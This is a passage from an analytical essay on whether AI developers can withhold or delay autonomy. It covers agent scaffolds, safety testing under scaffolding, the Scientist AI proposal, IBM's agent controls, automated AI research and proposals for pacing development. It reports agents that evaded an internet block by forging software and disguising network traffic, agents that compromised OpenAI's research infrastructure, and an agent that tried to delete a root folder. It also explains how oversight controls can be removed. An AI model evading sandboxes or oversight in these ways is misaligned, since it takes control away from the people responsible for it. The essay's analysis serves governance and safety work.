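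For coding, developers' own scaffolds seem to have little or no advantage. In the Vals AI results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. The differences could be partly luck, but they give no reason to think that a developer could keep coding agents weak by withholding a better scaffold. Starace's results leave that possibility more open for general assistant work.

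### What was withheld when no scaffold existed

GPT-4 could not work sensibly through a long task because developers did not yet know how to give it that ability, not because anyone was withholding it. Before Auto-GPT, the scaffold might have seemed to be the missing component. But if OpenAI had persuaded everyone not to write one, it would only have prevented a program that took two weeks to produce and did not work well.

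With later models, the loop itself became valuable. OpenJarvis's documentation informally estimates that a model scores about 30 per cent on SWE-bench when it has to write its repair without running anything, and that leading models score about 77 per cent in the loop. A difference in this direction makes sense, because a programmer who could never run the tests would also do much worse. Withholding the scaffold from a leading model would remove more than half of its measured ability.

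Deferring the step that turns a model into an agent would not delay basic coding agents for long. Mini-SWE-agent is free, installs with a single command and works with almost any model. SWE-bench (2025) published a command that let anyone repeat its GPT-5-mini test for $18. A person who already has access to a capable model can set up a basic coding agent in minutes, which is too little time for any outside response.

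The gap is longer for someone who doesn't have the model. A company that runs its model on its own computers controls the component that matters, because it can refuse a customer or limit what agents do. Nobody has that control over open-weight models. Dan and colleagues list Kimi K3, an open-weight model, at 97.5 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro V2 with mini-SWE-agent.

Future Combat Systems took years because engineers had to make radios, vehicles and sensors work together. A coding agent avoids most of that work because the command line already connects thousands of programs. When a connection fails, the model can often read the error and find another way. An agent that had to run a laboratory or move money between banks would need equipment, accounts and permissions that a short program can't provide, so the time between building its components and having a working agent could be much longer.

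Models can also do some of the engineering themselves. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold around a weaker model, LongCat-2.0, by studying its behaviour on three tasks. After four rounds, LongCat's average score on those tasks had risen by 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its score on other tasks of the same type rose by 0.06, and the same changes raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.03. The changes produced no clear gain on unrelated tasks. So even if a developer withheld a specialised scaffold, other people's models may soon be able to write one.

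### How far acting has moved into the weights

The theoretical dispute over scaffolds was about whether agency would come from readable programs or from training. Developers have since put great effort into training. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into a model's weights by letting the model practise in environments where it can act and see the results.

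The best evidence that this was the decisive change is that scores vary widely even when the scaffold stays nearly the same. The loop lets models act, but some can hardly use that opportunity. With mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI recorded scores from 7.8 per cent for Command A to 97.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

The special tools have also become less important. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 with three other versions of Claude Code: one without the file-editing tools, one without the command line, and one from a year earlier. The number of tasks it solved, out of 45, never differed from its usual result by more than one. They cite another study that tested the same model with 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold and found no significant gain in its score, while the amount of text it processed nearly doubled.

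A model tends to work in the same way in different scaffolds. Liu and Han compared the files edited in pairs of attempts, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same files. The average was 0.80 when they repeated a run, 0.79 when they changed the scaffold, and 0.74 when they changed the model. The differences are modest, but they suggest that the model has more influence than the scaffold on which parts of a program an agent changes.

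Scaffolds seem to have mattered more for older models. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2 per cent with much more. With newer models, the difference between a minimal scaffold and an elaborate one on similar tasks is usually a few points. This would be expected if newer models had learned in training to do work that scaffolds used to do.

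Rising scores in a fixed scaffold show that the models improved, but not which kind of training improved them. A newer model may know more about programming, or remember more of the published repairs, without being any better at acting over many steps. To separate these explanations, a developer could train one copy of a model on long tasks with tools and another only on answering questions, then run both in the same loop. Liu and Han cite a fairly similar comparison, in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the original models varied far less. Training can clearly put habits of acting into the weights, but some of those habits may work only in familiar scaffolds.

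Starace's results also suggest that better models don't always need scaffolds less. He had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to them. The gaps on the easier questions fit that prediction, at 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but on the harder ones they were 26, 22 and 28. A strong model may no longer need help with routine work but still benefit from it near the limit of its abilities.

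For software work, the evidence on balance favours training as the main cause. A company that wants a model to fix bugs over several hours will train it to plan, try things and recover from mistakes, and those skills are useful for many other tasks. The company therefore takes the larger step towards autonomy while improving what looks like another component, before it decides whether to release an agent.

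### Whether safety tests on the model alone still hold

The case for building parts separately assumes that developers can learn something useful by testing each part. Most safety tests for language models send a question directly to the model and score the answer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, checked whether models would get the same scores inside scaffolds.

He tested six leading models on four benchmarks. Three measured social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The fourth measured whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers:

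- In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a notepad.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it.
- In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the results.

The first two scaffolds each lowered the safety score by an average of 0.8 points across all the models and benchmarks. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as having no practical importance. Map-reduce lowered the score by an average of 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

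Part of the map-reduce drop may reflect a change in what the test measured rather than in how the model behaved. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when the scaffold split them up, the copies of the model working on the parts usually did not see the answer options. Gringras found that changing a question from multiple choice to open-ended could by itself move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points.

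The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better. No one could have predicted this from testing only the bare models, or from testing the scaffold with just one of them. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each combination.

The two small averages are encouraging for testing components separately, but they cover a narrow kind of safety. The ReAct agents had no access to the web or to anyone's files, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had the data. In the other runs, it just answered a question. The study therefore shows that a simple scaffold doesn't change a model's answers much on average, but it can't show how the model would behave with the power to do harm.

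Some misbehaviour appears only when a model can act. When Dan and colleagues blocked their coding agents from the internet, some agents that could not download software forged it instead. In one run with a Gemini model, the agent disguised a forbidden network request as permitted traffic, but the block still stopped it. A test made up only of questions has no network block for a model to get around. The researchers found these cases because they had combined the components into working agents and watched what the agents did.

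Testing every combination would be a lot of work. Gringras calculated that a test needs about 500 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5.8-point drop in one combination. Six models, four ways of running them and four benchmarks make 96 combinations, which would need about 48,000 questions. Each new model or scaffold adds more, and users will write scaffolds that the developer has never seen.

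A developer that puts off building agents altogether has an even harder problem, because it will have tested only the bare model, while its customers can add a loop that makes it an agent on the day of release. The developer would learn more by privately building and testing agents before release, but it would then have taken, inside the company, the step it meant to defer.

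## Attempts to withhold autonomy from AI systems

If customers can add the agent loop themselves, a developer who wants to withhold autonomy has to hold back something else. Recent proposals would hold back a model's goals, its freedom to run code, its intelligence or its part in building the next model. These proposals differ in how much work they leave for someone who wants to finish the system.

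### A model without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. They think an AI needs three things, which they call the pillars of agency, before people could lose control of it:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to it. A person who is awake but completely paralysed may be very intelligent and still have no way to affect the world.
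- *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that estimates the chance of rain can do so without preferring any kind of weather.
- *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control. They hold back two in case one measure fails, so Scientist AI would have no goals and its only action would be to report probabilities.

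Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would produce theories that might explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The inference machine would take a question and a possible answer, average the theories' predictions using those weights, and return the probability that the answer is true. Suppose two theories of a chemical process explain the data equally well, but only one predicts an explosion. Scientist AI should report a 50 per cent chance of an explosion, whereas a conventionally trained network might settle on the other theory and report almost no chance.

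Scientists could use the system to choose experiments. Developers could also use it to check agents' actions and block any whose estimated chance of causing harm was too high. They could build a first version of this check by fine-tuning an existing model. The full system is still a research plan, and its training methods have so far worked only on short theories in narrow fields.

Someone else could supply the missing pillars fairly easily. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could keep asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, use a scaffold to carry out the answers, and feed the results back. If the system returned only probabilities, the user would also need something to suggest actions, but an ordinary language model could do that:

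```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    options = other_model(goal, history, 20 suggestions)
    for each option:
        ask Scientist AI how likely it is to help reach the goal
    run the option with the highest probability
    add the result to history
```

A task with 50 steps would take 1,000 questions, which might be slow and expensive, but the program is short. The agent might not be very good, since the scaffold experiments suggest today's coding agents get most of their ability from training. It could still do better than Auto-GPT did, because a system that predicts accurately can also predict which action will work. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model to act.

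As with coding agents, the remaining gap depends mainly on who has the weights. If the developer published them, a programmer might build a crude agent within days. If the developer kept them on its own computers, it could use a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions. An outsider would then have to steal the weights or train a similar system, which could take much longer. None of this would slow the developer itself, or a government that could give it orders. Bengio and colleagues say that laws and treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

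Scientist AI offers more protection against accidents than withholding a scaffold does. If the system really had no goals, it would have no reason to work around its restrictions, so a person would have to take the final step of making it autonomous. A model that has already learned to act offers no such assurance, even without a scaffold.

### A line that coding agents may already have crossed

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) against building fully autonomous agents. They define these as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think the risks to people grow as users give up control, and they prefer agents that people still partly control.

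Their scale has five levels:

| Term | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of the program's paths to follow |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate each level with a line or two of code. The fourth level is a loop that runs until the model's output ends it. At the fifth, the model writes code for the user's request and the program runs that code. Higher levels generally require less programming, because the model makes decisions that the developer would otherwise have to code. In Future Combat Systems, joining the parts was years of extra work, but for these AI systems the final step can consist of removing restrictions.

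Coding agents are hard to place on this scale. Mini-SWE-agent runs whatever commands the model writes, which fits the table's description of a fully autonomous agent. Under the fuller definition, it might not be fully autonomous, because developers usually give such agents a time limit and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage.

The classification then depends on whether the sandbox contains the system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, says that in July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Mitchell and colleagues had warned that freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control. Agents that get past their limits can become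 fully autonomous by this definition without anyone having decided to give them full autonomy.

Once multi-step agents exist, a rule against fully autonomous agents would delay full autonomy very little, because a programmer could turn a multi-step agent into a fully autonomous one in minutes. To create a long delay, the rule would have to stop developers at a lower level of autonomy, perhaps by allowing only a fixed list of simple tools. That would ban the coding agents that companies now rely on, much as a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would ban Ukraine's remotely controlled robots.

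The rule could still help governments respond faster to a violation, since they would already have agreed that such agents are unacceptable. But they might spend months arguing about whether a particular sandbox counted as a limit set in advance.

### What developers hold back in practice

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. Each developer described how their team had tried to reduce one risk. The table gives the number who described each control and an estimate of what someone would have to do to undo it.

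| Control | Developers | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves or revises the agent's actions | 7 | Change a setting or delete a check |
| The agent has limited tools or a limited environment | 8 | Connect another tool |
| Access rules restrict its data and tools | 9 | Get permission from whoever controls them |
| It follows fixed steps or gives fixed kinds of output | 15 | Rewrite part of the program |

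Some developers used several of these controls. The counts are probably too low, because someone describing how their team prevented data leaks had little reason to mention human approval. The study therefore doesn't show that the other 28 agents acted without approval, and practice at other companies may differ.

A permission check and a missing tool can look similar to the user but leave very different gaps between the system and full autonomy. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices might be connected to the bank but have to ask an employee before each payment. Or it might only be able to prepare the payments, so that the employee has to log in to the bank to send them.

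A programmer could make the first version pay by itself in about a minute by deleting the check that prevents this. To make the second version do the same, someone would have to write the connection to the bank, which might take a coding agent an afternoon, and then persuade the bank to issue a login, which might take weeks. Most of the extra time comes from needing the agreement of the bank, which is an outside party and can refuse.

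Leaving out a tool also protects against failures that a permission check can miss. A tired employee may approve a bad payment, but an agent without a payment tool can't send it. An agent may also ignore its instructions. The developers typically wrote their agents' rules into the prompt, and one admitted that such constraints were "not really constraints".

However, leaving out a tool works only if the agent cannot do the same thing with the tools it has left. IBM's cybersecurity team flagged one agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. An agent with a command line could do this without a special tool for deleting files. Another developer dealt with a similar problem by restricting which tools the agent could use together. For example, the agent could not use a database of confidential sales figures together with Google Search, because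 it might leak the figures in a query.

Commercial pressure discourages developers from using the stronger controls. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 mentioned the extra engineering work. One said that the agent became less valuable the more they limited its tools. A permission check preserves more of that value, since the agent can still do the whole job once somebody agrees, so developers have a reason to choose it even though it is the easiest control to remove.

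### AI that builds its successor

In 2026, the final step that attracted the most attention was letting AI develop the next generation of AI without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought AI systems would soon be able to do this.

OpenAI now describes its goal more cautiously. In October 2025 it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026 chief executive Sam Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers", and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* called this a retreat and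 left open whether the reasons were technical or social. In September OpenAI kept the March 2028 date for an automated researcher but said it would work under human supervision.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
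|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

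Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, where "leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI counts successful tasks, Google DeepMind counts code changes and Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take a person.

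### Is the human share a choice?

OpenAI's figures come close to testing whether the work would still get done without people. On more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, agents did not succeed alone, so people were contributing more than permission. Agents also seem weak at finding new ideas. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which leading models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the published method's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

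Other human involvement is clearly a choice. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data-processing system, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer may have caught mistakes in other cases, but here Claude had already done the technical work. OpenAI says people decide which ideas to pursue and whether to deploy a system. Agents do very little high-level planning there, possibly because researchers either don't trust the agents' judgment or want to do the planning themselves.

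Google DeepMind's 88 per cent probably includes both kinds of case. An engineer may steer a change because the agent would otherwise get it wrong, or because the company requires someone to review it. To tell them apart, the company would have to let agents attempt the same changes alone.

The limit on replacing researchers altogether seems to be mainly technical for now, but it could disappear quickly. If a research project consists of ten tasks in a row and any failure ruins it, an agent that succeeds at 46 per cent of tasks would finish about one project in 2,400. At 90 per cent it would finish about a third of them, and at 99 per cent about nine in ten. Real agents can retry, and some tasks are much harder than others. Even so, people could go from being necessary on almost every project to being necessary on very few in a short time.

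This changes what the March 2028 target means for the gap test. Some of the components will be missing until the automated researcher works, which OpenAI has scheduled for about 15 months from now. If it works as planned, human supervision will be only a company rule. OpenAI could then take the final step, perhaps within a day, by giving the system permission to set its own priorities and start its own training runs.

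Outsiders therefore have more time to prepare now than they would have to respond later. They depend heavily on what the companies disclose. OpenAI supports requiring companies to report publicly on their progress towards self-improvement. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

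### Slowing the last step

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If governments had ways to check on companies and slow them down before the need arose, both detection and action would take less time, though the letter would not lengthen the gap by itself.

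Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

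The wait is a restraint period with a fixed length. Suppose evaluators need 20 days to find a serious problem, officials need 40 to decide on a response, and an order to stop takes 5 to carry out. The whole process would take 65 days, which is too long for a 60-day wait but short enough for a 90-day one. Forty days would be fast for a government, given that Iran breached its deal for 32 months without the limits being restored. A law that specified in advance which test results would stop the model could save officials much of that time.

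If a company broke the rule, it could use the model long before the wait ended, because the model would already exist and engineers might need only hours to connect it to the company's research software. Bostrom's late pause has the same weakness. The main protection would be the evaluators inside the company, provided they could see how the model was being used and report it without the company's permission.

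The temptation to cheat could be strong. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers would lose less from Amodei's wait than this suggests, because they could keep using the previous model.

A company could also use its computers for other work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2 per cent for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Under Amodei's plan, work on other models and tools could similarly continue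 during the wait, so the new model might have more to work with when the wait ended.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The criticism is plausible, because a large laboratory can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small one trying to catch up. But the wait would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use those two or three months to close the gap. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, the plan might still give the government time to act. His accusation matters more for whether Congress would pass such a law.

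OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would hold back intelligence, the pillar that Scientist AI would keep. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

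A company might have to train a stronger model to break such a limit, which usually takes much longer than changing a permission and uses computers that outsiders can look for. The proposal would therefore provide a longer gap than the others if the limit were well below the dangerous level. But setting the limit would be difficult because AI abilities are uneven. Regulators would have to decide how to compare a person with an agent that succeeds at 79 per cent of one kind of research task and 25 per cent of another.

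### AI breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 expresses its limit on AI as a breakout time, an idea borrowed from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. A skilled and well-funded team starting from the permitted models should need at least two to three years to build one that could improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by restricting models, chips or both, and would tighten the limits if someone published a more efficient training method.

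Of these proposals, this one fits the gap test best because it sets the gap first and derives the limits from it. A gap of two to three years would be long enough for the one-year response that negotiators had in mind for Iran. The extra time is a margin for error, meant to keep the true gap at a year or more even if the estimate is badly wrong.

The author says that progress with uranium, unlike progress with AI, does not speed itself up. This is true of quantity, since enriching a second 25 kilograms takes as much work as the first, but not of grade, because most of the work comes early. A limit of 60 per cent enrichment would leave only about 3 per cent of the work, even though that level might look well below weapons grade. Enrichment therefore supports the author's main recommendation, to base the limit on the time remaining rather than on how dangerous a permitted model looks today.

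AI adds another difficulty, because each model can speed up the work on the next. If *W* is the work left, in years at today's pace, and the pace doubles every *D* years, the remaining gap is

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *W* × ln 2 / *D*).

If three years of work remain at the current pace, and that pace doubles every year, the gap is about 19 months. If the pace doubles every six months, the gap is about 14 months. An estimate that ignored this acceleration would put the gap at three years and meet the proposal's own standard, even though the true gap would be under two years.

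Real estimates would be much rougher. Even for uranium, where the work left can be calculated, two estimates for Iran's stock differed almost threefold. Nobody has a similar unit for measuring the work left to build a self-improving AI. Regulators could test how much faster researchers work with the current models, but they would still have to guess how many discoveries remain.

The author thought that full self-improvement was only one to two years away, so freezing AI at its current level would not be enough. Under the proposal, developers would therefore destroy the weights of their strongest models, including GPT-6. But anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep a copy, and the author put the best of these only six to eight months behind the leading models. Going back to that level would leave full self-improvement roughly 18 to 32 months away at the current pace. Destroying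 weights alone might therefore not reach even the two-year minimum, and restrictions on chips would have to provide the rest.

Chips may be easier to control than centrifuges, because a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors would still have to find the many chips that companies have already bought. Researchers would also remember how they had trained the destroyed models, just as Iranian engineers kept what they had learned from better centrifuges. Rebuilding the models would therefore probably be faster than building them the first time.
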